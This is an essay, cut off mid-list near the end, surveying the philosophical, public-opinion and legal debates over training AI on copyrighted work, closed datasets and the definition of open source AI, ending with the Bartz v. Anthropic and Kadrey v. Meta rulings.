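In his 2026 article *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, James McIntyre tries to show that a right against AI training need not be ad hoc. He accepts, in a summary in the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), that anyone who calls training theft must show that it violates property rights "in a way that does not also restrict human learning and inspiration". He has two arguments for a right that meets this condition.

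The more ambitious argument supposes that creators have the patent-like right that Shoemaker rejected. This right would apply to both people and machines. But people also have a right to freedom of thought, which typically overrides the creator's right when a person studies a picture. An AI system has no such freedom, so nothing overrides the creator's right, and the company training the system needs permission. Rights often work like this. A landowner may have to let an injured walker shelter in a barn, but doesn't have to let a company store machinery there.

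If this argument succeeds, it answers the charge of being ad hoc, because an existing human right explains the difference. But creators may not have the patent-like right, and Bozenhard reports that McIntyre himself is ultimately sceptical because of the nature of authorship.

The argument is also only about whether the machine has freedoms, but the people who build and use it have freedoms too. *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) derives a right to train from the human rights to science, culture and artistic expression. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that people who can legally access information should be free to analyse it and build on it. The essay appears on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but a historian who trains a small model on old letters could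 make the same argument.

McIntyre could reply that freedom of thought protects what happens in a person's mind, not running files through a data centre. But selling pictures doesn't happen in the mind either. An illustrator who learns from a rival and then competes with her would need another freedom, perhaps freedom of expression or of trade, and a developer could try to claim that freedom too. The argument therefore supports the freedom to learn better than it supports the freedom to sell what one has learned to make.

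McIntyre prefers his other argument, which doesn't need such a broad right. An art gallery can ban cameras and still let visitors look at the paintings for as long as they like. Similarly, a website owner can block crawlers that collect training data while admitting ordinary readers. The restriction applies to a copying technology, so human visitors can learn as much as before. The argument doesn't require anyone to own a style or decide what goes on inside a model. It also gives a reason to object when a developer ignores a "do not train" signal without breaking the law, just as there is reason to object when a visitor takes photographs in a gallery that forbids them.

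Of the proposals in this exchange, this one comes closest to restricting machines without restricting people. Its weakness is that the gallery's owner, not the painter, has the right to ban cameras, whereas McIntyre wants to show that creators can decide which technologies may copy their work. According to Bozenhard, McIntyre recognizes this problem and replies that creators can sometimes negotiate protection from the owner.

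Bozenhard thinks only a few very famous artists have that kind of power. The others depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on large platforms for an audience. A platform can change its rules, or train its own models on what users post, as Meta does with public posts on Instagram and Facebook. An illustrator who objects can leave, but she will probably lose most of her audience.

Even an illustrator with her own website has only partial protection. She can block crawlers there, but a fan may repost her picture on a site that allows them. If she publishes a book, a developer can buy a copy and scan it at home, where no gallery rules apply. McIntyre's right covers the place where a work is on display, so restrictions in one place don't protect copies elsewhere.

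### Inspirational responsibility

McIntyre doubts that human and machine learning differ in a way that matters morally. Bozenhard thinks they do, because people can be responsible for how they use other people's work and AI systems can't. He calls this "inspirational responsibility". Its moral side concerns credit and respect for other creators, and its aesthetic side concerns whether the borrower has made anything worthwhile. Readers praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. They blame plagiarists for dishonesty, and may blame a writer of fan fiction for adding nothing interesting. It even makes sense to ask a person to justify reading a book full of misogynistic jokes, but not to ask a model why it extracted patterns from it.

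Bozenhard argues that artistic life depends on this kind of responsibility. Without it, people would care less about originality and credit, and artists would have less reason to trust one another. He concludes that this responsibility deserves protection and that it offers a basis for restricting AI training alone.

Most philosophers would agree that today's models can't bear responsibility, though Bozenhard notes that some dissent. But this doesn't clearly give an artist the right to refuse. A camera can't bear responsibility either, but the photographer can answer for its pictures, and the people who choose a model's training data can likewise explain their choice or fail to. Bozenhard considers this reply in the case of objectionable material and answers that responsibility might then be spread among too many people. That may be true of a dataset scraped from the whole web, but it wasn't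 true of Meta's decision to use pirated books, which employees referred up to Mark Zuckerberg.

Bozenhard acknowledges that he has not yet worked out what property right would follow from his idea, so he has described a difference between people and models but not what creators may forbid. His idea better explains why artists care about credit, which is part of borrowing responsibly.

The word "learning" may make the problem look harder than it is. Michiel Smit, a jurist and historian at Leiden University, traces disputes about AI and copyright to a few metaphors, such as networks that "learn" and "memorize". McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, and by that definition both people and models learn. A critic who describes training as saving files and computing statistics from them will see less resemblance to a student in a museum. Both descriptions are accurate,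 and neither settles whether the artist has a right to object.

### Consent, credit and payment

Campaigners often make three demands at once. *The Author Is Sovereign* (2025), a manifesto, asserts the author's right to be "asked, acknowledged, and fairly compensated". But these are separate demands, and a developer can meet any one of them while failing the other two. Suppose an illustrator has drawn a fox, still owns the copyright, and learns that a developer wants to train on it:

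| What happens | Consent | Credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks to include the fox in a free research dataset without artists' names, and she agrees | Yes | No | No |
| The developer copies the fox without asking, and prints her name beside it in a public list of training data | No | Yes | No |
| The law lets the developer use the fox without asking or naming her, but makes it pay her a fee | No | No | Yes |

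Goetze's appeal to custom and both of McIntyre's arguments support consent. Consent can be more detailed than yes or no. The illustrator might allow a museum to train a program that identifies animals in drawings, but refuse a company that sells pictures of foxes. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for letting creators make these distinctions. It also notes that many owners of online content don't trust anyone to carry out their preferences.

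Certification schemes accept consent from whoever holds the rights, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that many working authors have transferred theirs. Their contracts may not entitle them to extra money when the new owner licenses the work. If the illustrator had sold all rights in the fox, a valid licence could leave her with no say, credit or fee.

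Credit is the demand that interferes least with training. *Dream machine* (2026) observes that developers could keep training and still identify the creators whose work shaped an output. This is difficult in practice because millions of pictures may each have a tiny influence on a single new one. Musical AI, a company that raised $4.5 million in January 2026, says it can calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and wants to base licensing on the result.

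In many countries authors also have moral rights, chiefly the right to be named and the right to object to distortion of their work. Despite the name, these are legal rights, and they can still apply when a copyright exception does. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) cites an earlier opinion by Szpunar, which says that the right to a work's integrity may rule out a use even when an exception covers it. A European developer with a valid exception for training might therefore still violate an author's moral rights by leaving out her name. This remains untested for training data, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* found no such application in any of the legal instruments it examined.

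Bambauer and Woods (2024), in *AI Artists and Anti Moral Rights*, find US intellectual property law so hostile to moral rights that bills to extend them are almost certain to fail. They advise artists to argue about money instead. That may be good tactics, but it will not get artists credit for their work.

Some creators would rather not be credited. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of creative workers, found that some worried that their reputations would suffer if their names were linked to whatever a model produced. Others thought the credit belonged to their employer, which already owned what they made at work. These workers tended to be less attached to that work and were content with their wages as payment for it.

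The natural answer to the free-riding complaint is to pay creators, which doesn't require letting them veto the use of their work. Senftleben (2025), in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, proposes paying authors while removing copyright as an obstacle for developers. This would satisfy an illustrator who is worried about her income, but not one who doesn't want her work used to train an image generator at all.

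Who receives the money depends on the scheme. In Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a licensing requirement would do little for underpaid artists because publishers and studios have much more bargaining power. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares giving artists new rights to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bully also takes. This objection is strong against a right that artists can sign away, but much weaker against a payment that the law sends directly to them.

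A fee for each work in a dataset is also a poor remedy for displacement. It pays the illustrator whose fox the developer used, but not a colleague who kept her drawings offline and lost just as many commissions. Public funding of the kind Shoemaker recommends could reach both. Whose pictures are in the dataset matters if the aim is to respect artists' wishes about their own work, but much less if it is to help people who lose their living.

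### What people think of training without consent

Members of the public who answered one recent survey were firmly in favor of consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of AI practitioners in academia and industry with those of the general public. They collected 336 responses in 2025 and kept 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public after removing people who claimed to work in AI but rated their own knowledge of it as low.

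Among practitioners, 64 percent opposed training on copyrighted work without consent and 31 percent favoured it. Among the public, 90 percent opposed it and 4 percent favoured it. Many people fear that AI will replace them at work, so the public has an interest in opposing the practice. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive, and point to a possible conflict of interest, since faster research can advance practitioners' careers. Most practitioners still opposed the practice, even though their field benefits from it.

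Loakman and Lin recruited a self-selected sample through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people answer one another's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to take part. The figures are therefore not estimates for any country's population, although a more representative sample would have to differ greatly from this one to turn 90 percent into a minority.

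The wording of the question matters more. Respondents had to say whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, without "explicit informed consent". The question didn't mention copyright, so someone could have answered no because she didn't want a company to use her holiday photographs, without having any view about novelists. It also left out credit and payment, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would accept training without consent if the developer paid.

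For *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), Lamb, Brown and Grossman surveyed 137 fiction writers in May 2024, whose median income from writing was $1,500, and closely analysed the written answers of 16 who were both queer and disabled. These writers considered generative AI ethically unacceptable because developers had used copyrighted work without authorization. They also expected it to make their precarious living worse. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through writers' online groups and the lead author's own contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. It does show that writers can object to unauthorized training and, as a separate complaint, fear for their income.

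Public opinion can't establish that creators have a right. Majorities have approved of serious wrongs and condemned harmless things, and a poll can't settle whether training is like stealing grain or studying in a museum. But opinion is directly relevant to an argument from custom like Goetze's. If nearly everyone who posts material online accepted training as a normal use of it, a developer could reasonably take their silence as permission. Loakman and Lin's survey suggests that they don't accept it. Answers from 2025 can't prove what people expected when they posted a picture in 2015, but they make it hard to argue that a permissive custom has developed since then.

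The answers may also depend on who trains the model. Loakman and Lin asked only about companies, and they suggest that the public may dislike seeing private organizations profit from the work of people they haven't paid. They speculate that owners would be more willing to license their work for models that are free for anyone to use. An illustrator might gladly let a project use her drawing of a fox if it shares its results with everyone, but refuse a company that keeps its results to itself.

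## The dispute over closed datasets

Large developers hold a great deal of closed data, and critics object even to the part that would pass a purely legal test. Some think it gives the developers an unfair advantage, and others complain that they can't check what is in it. An illustrator who refuses permission only to companies that keep their data to themselves objects more to the secrecy than to the copying.

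### What developers keep closed

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) sorts AI companies' data by who owns and controls it. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Closed data comes mostly from a company's own products and from contracts, but scanned books and commissioned work can be closed too.

| Closed data | How the developer gets it | Who else could get it | What the contributors agreed to |
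|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | People talk to its chatbot | Only a company with a popular chatbot of its own could collect anything similar | Terms of service, often with a chance to opt out |
| Platform posts and videos | People upload them to a service it owns | Companies that the platform chooses to license | Terms of service, which may have changed since the upload |
| Search and click records | Its search engine logs what people look for and which results they choose | Hardly anyone, since it takes a search engine that millions of people use | Terms of service for a tool they used to find something else |
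| Exclusively licensed archives | It signs a contract with the owner | Nobody, while the exclusivity lasts | Whatever their own contracts with the owner allow |
| Privately scanned books | It buys printed copies and scans them | Anyone who can afford to buy and scan the same books | The sale of a copy, but not training |
| Commissioned expert work | It pays doctors or programmers, for example, to write and correct answers | Anyone who can hire similar people | A paid job, done for this purpose |

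Agreeing to terms of service is a much weaker form of consent than signing a contract. According to Radsch, most platform companies gave themselves permission to train on users' content without explicitly notifying them, and usually include everyone by default. Meta offered no opt-out until users protested and went to court, and then offered one only to Europeans. Someone who put family photographs on Facebook in 2012 has agreed to AI training only by keeping her account open.

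The public can view some closed data. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions and transcripts, and anyone can watch most of it. Google trains on this material but has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. X likewise shared its users' posts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and restricted how others could use them.

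Other platforms sell access. Radsch reports that Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI, and demanded that Microsoft pay too. After the Google deal, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a time only Google could index its new discussions. But Radsch reviewed the public information about AI licensing deals and found formal exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". Price is more likely than exclusivity to shut out small developers. Some deals also tie the data to one company's cloud service, and confidentiality clauses stop publishers from comparing offers.

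Radsch mainly argues that the advantage comes from combining these sources. A search engine's records help improve a model, and licensed archives improve it further. The better model can generate better synthetic data and attract more users, who then produce new records. A rival might license the same newspaper archive and still lack everything else. Large companies can also set the terms on which others take part. Radsch says publishers can't keep their articles out of Google's AI features without risking their place in its search results.

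Radsch cites critics of this account who argue that much proprietary data has substitutes, and concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as several companies can buy it. The size of the advantage in practice is an empirical question, separate from the moral argument about whether such an advantage would be fair.

### The fairness argument

Closed datasets could be unfair to the people who contributed to them. These people answered strangers' questions on Reddit to be helpful, or clicked on a search result because they needed a plumber. A company then combined their posts and clicks, each worth little alone, into a valuable dataset that only it can use. The contributors get no share of that value and have no say in how the data is used.

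This complaint covers more than the artists' complaints do. A click has no author and nobody owns the copyright in it, so a ruling for the novelists on every point still wouldn't apply to search records. But the complaint is weaker in one way, because most people put far less of themselves into a click than an illustrator puts into a drawing. They also got free use of the search engine in return.

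Closed data could also be unfair to rivals if they can't get into a position to collect similar data. Although a new company can hire doctors, it can't collect twenty years of past search records. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, an online discussion among open source developers, one commenter says that most of the work on many models goes into collecting and curating data. The commenter adds that people without access to that data are "not on the same playing field" and can't contribute.

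Google is the best example for this version of the argument, because a US judge found that it had unlawfully maintained its dominance in search, mainly through agreements that made it the default search engine. Google therefore has some of its search records because it broke the law. Radsch complains that the court's remedies did little about this, since Google keeps the data and can go on using it for AI.

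The two versions can conflict, so a critic who calls a closed dataset unfair has to say whom it is unfair to. Suppose a regulator made Reddit license its posts cheaply to every AI company. Small developers would benefit, but a woman who once described her divorce to comfort a stranger would have twenty companies training on her post instead of two. If the regulator instead required users' consent and most refused, new companies would get less data while older ones kept the models they had already trained.

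### The scrutiny argument

The other argument against closed data is that outsiders can't check what a company says about it, even if the company has treated everyone fairly. Suppose a small company trains a medical chatbot only on notes by doctors it paid well. It has deceived no contributor, and any rival could do the same. But when it tells a hospital that the notes cover children as well as adults, the hospital has to take its word for it.

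Developers make many such claims, for example that they removed personal information, that they used no pirated books, or that the training data did not include the questions in a published test. The last claim matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. Outsiders can prompt the finished model, but its replies are only indirect evidence of what it was trained on.

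The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, makes the same point about open-weight models. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that users who have only the weights can't fully study a model or verify that its output is trustworthy. It gives the example of researchers who added new information to Olmo's training data and then watched the model memorize or forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at several stages of training, and few developers publish either.

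The Olmo experiment shows what open data makes possible in research, but not that every developer must publish its data, since findings about one open model may also apply to closed ones. Whether they do depends on how similar the models' training was, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the closed models' data.

Checking a dataset doesn't always require publishing it. OpenAI's opponents in the New York litigation obtained its users' conversations, but the public did not. An independent auditor could be given similar private access. This would answer part of the scrutiny argument, but it wouldn't help rivals, who want to train on the data. It is also a weaker check than publication, because the public has to trust the auditor, and the auditor will mostly find problems that somebody thought to look for.

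### The defence of closed data

Good data is expensive because developers have to pay for the machines that remove duplicates from billions of web pages and for the doctors who write model answers. If a competitor could download the finished dataset the next day, the company that paid for it would bear the whole cost but get only part of the benefit. Developers would then have less reason to produce good data, and users would have worse models.

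Developers have no right to publish some data. The best evidence comes from advocates of openness, who have no interest in exaggerating the problem. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) notes that patients may agree to let a medical AI project use their records without agreeing to publication. It adds that the EU's text and data mining exception covers copying for training but gives no right to redistribute the works. A European developer could therefore lawfully train on a collection of articles that it could not lawfully share. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) lists copyright, personal data, trade secrets, government data and open data as separate systems of rules, each with its own constraints, so permission under one may not be enough.

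Secrecy is also normal in business, and people don't usually think it needs a special justification. A polling company sells its findings without handing over every respondent's answers, and a shop doesn't show its customer list to the shop next door.

A large advantage is not necessarily unfair. If a search engine has more records than its rivals because more people found it useful, it earned them much as a good restaurant earns its reputation. Nobody proposes making established restaurants share their reputations, even though new restaurants can't match them.

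Another defence of closed datasets is that openness invites lawsuits. *Explaining the concept of Data information* (Open Source Initiative, 2024) points out that the Pile was taken down after an accusation of copyright infringement. The group saw reasons to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on the same questionable material, but this was much harder to prove. A developer that publishes its data therefore takes a legal risk that its secretive competitors avoid. That risk explains why a company would keep its data closed, but it hardly justifies doing so. If a company hides a dataset only to avoid being held accountable for it, critics are right to want to see it.

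### Which defences fit which data

The defence works best for commissioned expert work. The developer paid for it, the experts knew what their work was for, and a rival with money can hire experts too. Critics can still ask whether the pay was decent. The argument for scrutiny applies equally here, but letting an auditor inspect the data would probably answer it.

Scanned books are a harder case because the developer paid for the copies and the scanning, and copyright may prevent it from publishing the files. But the authors agreed only to sell a book. Paying to scan it doesn't address an author's objection to training, just as paying to photocopy it wouldn't. The developer could also publish a list of titles without reproducing protected text or invading anyone's privacy, so commercial secrecy is the only reason left for withholding the list.

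The same distinction between data and a description of it applies to user conversations. Privacy is an excellent reason not to publish what people tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage, but it does not justify hiding how many conversations the developer used, from which years, and how it removed names. People who would hate to see a conversation published may also not have wanted a company to train on it. Someone can accept training and still object to publication, as the patients' example shows, but the patients had agreed to the training, and a setting that a user never noticed is poor evidence that she agreed too.

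Privacy is a weaker reason to keep public posts and videos closed, since anyone can already see them. A downloadable archive could still do harm, for instance by preserving posts that people later deleted. The cost defence is also partly right, because YouTube is expensive to run. But YouTube's users made the videos, and paying to host them doesn't obviously entitle Google to be the only company that can learn from them.

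Google's rule for YouTube is also hard to reconcile with its defence of training on public web pages. Google can reply that it lets website owners refuse, and that it is refusing as the owner of YouTube. That is consistent, but the right to refuse then belongs to the platform rather than to the person who made the video, and Google itself trains on YouTube videos.

Companies have a strong privacy argument for keeping search and click records closed. Searches reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names may not hide who made them. But a company can't claim that it simply earned its advantage when a court has found that it maintained its position unlawfully. Sharing statistics drawn from the records, or limiting how the company uses them in other products, may be a better remedy than publishing them.

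A developer that has licensed an archive can usually say truthfully that its contract forbids release. How far this excuses the developer depends on who wanted the restriction. A newspaper that depends on selling its articles has good reason to insist on it. But if the developer asked for secrecy or exclusivity, it can't treat the contract as an outside constraint.

### What openness would require

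Critics who want developers to open their data appeal to standards that predate chatbots. Under the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, data is open only if anyone may use, change and share it for any purpose. The owner may require credit and require that adapted versions stay open, but may set few other conditions. A dataset that permits only academic research fails this test, as does a collection of copyrighted web pages that is merely easy to download.

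Scientific reproducibility is a different standard. Other researchers should be able to repeat an experiment and see whether they get the same result. For that they need access to the data, but not the right to sell products made with it. Training a language model is hard to repeat exactly, so the realistic aim is similar results rather than identical weights.

Neither standard shows that a company does wrong by keeping its data closed. The Open Definition sets out what deserves to be called open, and reproducibility applies to people who present their work as science. A company that sells a chatbot without calling it open or scientific violates neither standard. The standards do count against a developer that wants a reputation for openness, or publishes research findings, while withholding what others would need to test its claims. People have long disagreed about how much such a developer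 must release.

### The quarrel over open source AI

Ordinary software is open source if programmers can get its source code, the text that people write and edit, under a licence that lets them use, change and share it. This requirement is usually phrased as access to the "preferred form" for making modifications. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code, because nobody writes its weights by hand.

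The Open Source Initiative spent several years working out an answer with more than 100 participants from 27 countries, and published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and what the Open Source Initiative calls "data information". This must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". It includes:

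- a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it
- a list of the publicly available data and where to find it
- a list of the data that third parties supply, including for a fee, and where to get it

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share the training data they can legally share, but need only provide a detailed description of data they can't, such as patient records. A hospital could use that description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

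The group had two main reasons for not requiring all training data to be open. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the project thought that training code mattered more than data for modifying a model. The group also expected a strict rule to confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models built from fully open data, while proprietary developers trained on whatever they liked. It foresaw, too, that a model could be open source in one country and not in another. The Pile, for example, appears to be legal to share in Japan but not clearly in Europe. A model might even stop being open source if someone took down a dataset after the model's release.

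Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, responded within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objected that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. He blamed the group's decision not to publish a standard that no existing system could meet, which he thought favoured companies that wanted the label for systems they had already built. Two existing systems, Pythia and Olmo, had come with their datasets, but the legal position of both datasets was uncertain. Kühn also asked why painters, novelists and musicians were absent when programmers decided what openness required of data made from their work.

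Kühn thought freely licensed public training data was the ideal, but said he did not know whether anything less was unacceptable. He expected that question to take at least a decade to settle, and wanted the group to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations.

The Free Software Foundation, which defends users' freedom to control their software, takes a stricter position. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, it wrote that "training data should be free" and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. But FOSS Force (2025) quotes its view that using a nonfree system can be just if the software in it is free and people can reasonably train it further or retrain it.

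*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a critic's post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, suggests a compromise in which developers would have to use data that the public can get, even if nobody has openly licensed it. The critic notes that Amazon's cloud service hosts Common Crawl for free, and finds it odd to treat the same archive as too legally risky for an open source model. This rule would satisfy people who want to inspect the data, but it wouldn't help bloggers who never agreed to have their work used for training, and it would exclude medical models.

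Describing a dataset without releasing it only partly answers the scrutiny and fairness arguments against closed data. A description gives outsiders something to question, but it is itself a claim about data they can't see. It answers the fairness argument only for those who can collect similar data. A hospital can follow another hospital's description, but a company without users can't collect a billion conversations by following one.

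### The quarrel since 2024

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, came close to voting on a proposal recorded in its *General Resolution* (2025). Under the proposal, a model released without its original training data or program would not meet the project's guidelines for free software, even if its licence did. Debian would have kept such models out of the main part of its system. The proposer, Mo Zhou, withdrew the proposal the next month. In Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he explains that the community was "underprepared" to vote and that the result would not have been convincing.

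A year after the definition appeared, two of its early critics told FOSS Force (2025) that they hadn't changed their minds. Bruce Perens, who co-founded the Open Source Initiative, said the definition was supposed to reduce "openwashing", the practice of calling things open source when they aren't, but that openwashing was still the problem. Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, avoids the term "open source AI" where she can and prefers to describe how open each part is, such as the software, the weights and the data. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) found that data was still the obstacle to agreement in May 2026, with no consensus on how to license it or even on who should decide.

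Later that month, the digital ministers of the G7 group of large economies approved a set of labels that the Open Source Initiative had helped to draft. The G7 (2026) text isn't binding. All four labels require free release of the weights and the code for running the model, and they differ in what else the developer must provide:

| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
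| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required unless sharing is legally or technically impossible, in which case a detailed description |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts some uses | Not required | Not required |

These labels offer something to both sides: people who think only full release should count as open source get a separate top category, and medical models can still qualify as open source. In its account of the negotiations, the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the G7 version excuses developers from publishing data only when publication is impossible. A developer that finds release too expensive or wants to keep an advantage could still keep its data closed, but would have to use another label.

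The labels make it easier to describe new models accurately. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a European forum discussion, Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark model in October under a licence with commercial restrictions, which would put it in the bottom row. The participants could name only a few fully open-source models, among them Olmo and Apertus.

The Open Source Initiative hasn't replaced its definition. In September 2026 it still described open source AI as including either the training data or a detailed account of it. The next month it held a meeting in North Carolina to examine the definition's impact. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) presents the meeting as the first in a series about the definition's future. The Free Software Foundation hasn't changed its position either. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible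 AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it lists "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their own computing.

The definition of open source AI matters legally because the EU's AI Act exempts open source AI from some of its rules. Under a loose definition, a company could gain the exemption and still withhold most of its data. The G7's wording is stricter, but it leaves unclear whether sharing is "legally impossible" when the only obstacle is a secrecy clause that the developer chose to sign. Where the obstacle is copyright, the answer depends on the country. A developer that could publish its dataset in Japan might have to withhold it in Europe, and in the United States it might not know whether it could publish until a court ruled.

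## Whether the law gives a clear and stable answer

Legal status can settle an argument about training data only if people can determine it. Bruni's *Training on Trial* reports that nearly one hundred US copyright suits over generative AI were active in early 2026, and that only two had produced a ruling on whether a developer may train a language model on books. The federal district court for Northern California issued both rulings in June 2025, two days apart. The developer won on training in both cases, but the judges reasoned so differently that a developer could win before one and lose before the other.

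### What Anthropic bought and what it took

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of *Bartz v. Anthropic* in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

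Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but didn't pursue the conversations. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The scans and the pirated files went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep "forever", and engineers trained successive models on selections from it.

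Anthropic wanted the judge to treat all this copying as a single use, training. Alsup analysed three uses separately and applied the four fair use factors to each:

| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
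| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup regarded training as highly "transformative", the courts' term for copying that serves a new purpose. He compared the models to readers who study good writers and then write something of their own. He wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to charge people every time they remembered a book or drew on it, though they may have to pay to get the book in the first place.

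Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. This didn't change the result, because other software filtered what Claude showed its users, and the authors didn't claim that users had seen any copied passages. If Claude had printed chapters of Bartz's novels, the authors would have had a different case.

The authors also argued that Anthropic hadn't needed their books. Alsup accepted that it could have used other books, or paid staff writers to produce examples of good prose. But a model needs so much text that Anthropic would have wanted hundreds of thousands of books even if books were a small part of its training text. He thought that using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other.

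Alsup held that the scans were fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned the paper copies, destroyed each one as it made the digital copy, and didn't share the files outside the company. It therefore had as many copies as it had bought, in a form easier to store and search. Alsup assumed the authors lost some sales of digital editions as a result, but held that copyright doesn't entitle them to charge a buyer again for a change of format.

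Anthropic had no comparable justification for its pirated library. It had paid for none of the books, had not trained on all of them, and kept even those it had decided never to train on again. Its own lawyer conceded at the hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file and deleted it immediately. But he didn't need to decide that, since Anthropic had deleted nothing. The ruling against Anthropic therefore concerns building a permanent library from pirated files, and a developer that deleted its pirated files immediately after training could still argue that its case is different.

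### A settlement instead of an appeal

A jury was due to decide in December 2025 what Anthropic owed for the pirated library. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), the damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known US copyright settlement. Alsup gave preliminary approval before retiring, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Some authors had objected that the sum was too small, but she replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial.

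The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) adds that authors and publishers divide the $3,000, which is before fees and expenses, and that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and got just over $101 million, or about $210 per book.

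Anthropic had pirated more than seven million copies. Many were duplicates, and the settlement covers only books that met certain conditions, including timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. A novelist whose publisher never registered her book gets nothing from the fund, even if Anthropic pirated it too. An author whose book Anthropic only bought and scanned also gets nothing, because the money compensates for piracy. Anthropic did not have to pay anyone for training.

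An Anthropic lawyer told Reuters that the ruling on training "remains the law today". The ruling stands, but TechSpot points out that it won't be reviewed on appeal and sets no binding national precedent. A district judge's decision doesn't bind other district judges, even in the same court, as one of Alsup's colleagues showed two days later.

### Why Meta won

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over the training of Llama. Meta had first tried to license books, and had discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license trade books for AI training, and that no organization existed to license on behalf of all of them. Meta then trained on books from LibGen and later from Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries.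 Its downloads included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

Judge Vince Chhabria opened his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) by saying that training generative AI on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He still ruled for Meta, explaining that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered the evidence for the right one.

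Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he considered harm to the market the most important factor. He described three ways in which authors might prove such harm:

- **Reproduction:** people could read the books through the model instead of buying them. This failed because no expert could make Llama produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books.
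- **Lost licence fees:** Meta could have paid the authors for permission to train. Chhabria held that this loss doesn't count, since every plaintiff in a fair use case could say that the defendant should have bought a licence for the very use in dispute.
- **Market dilution:** machine-written books could cut the sales of human ones, even if none of them copies anyone's wording.

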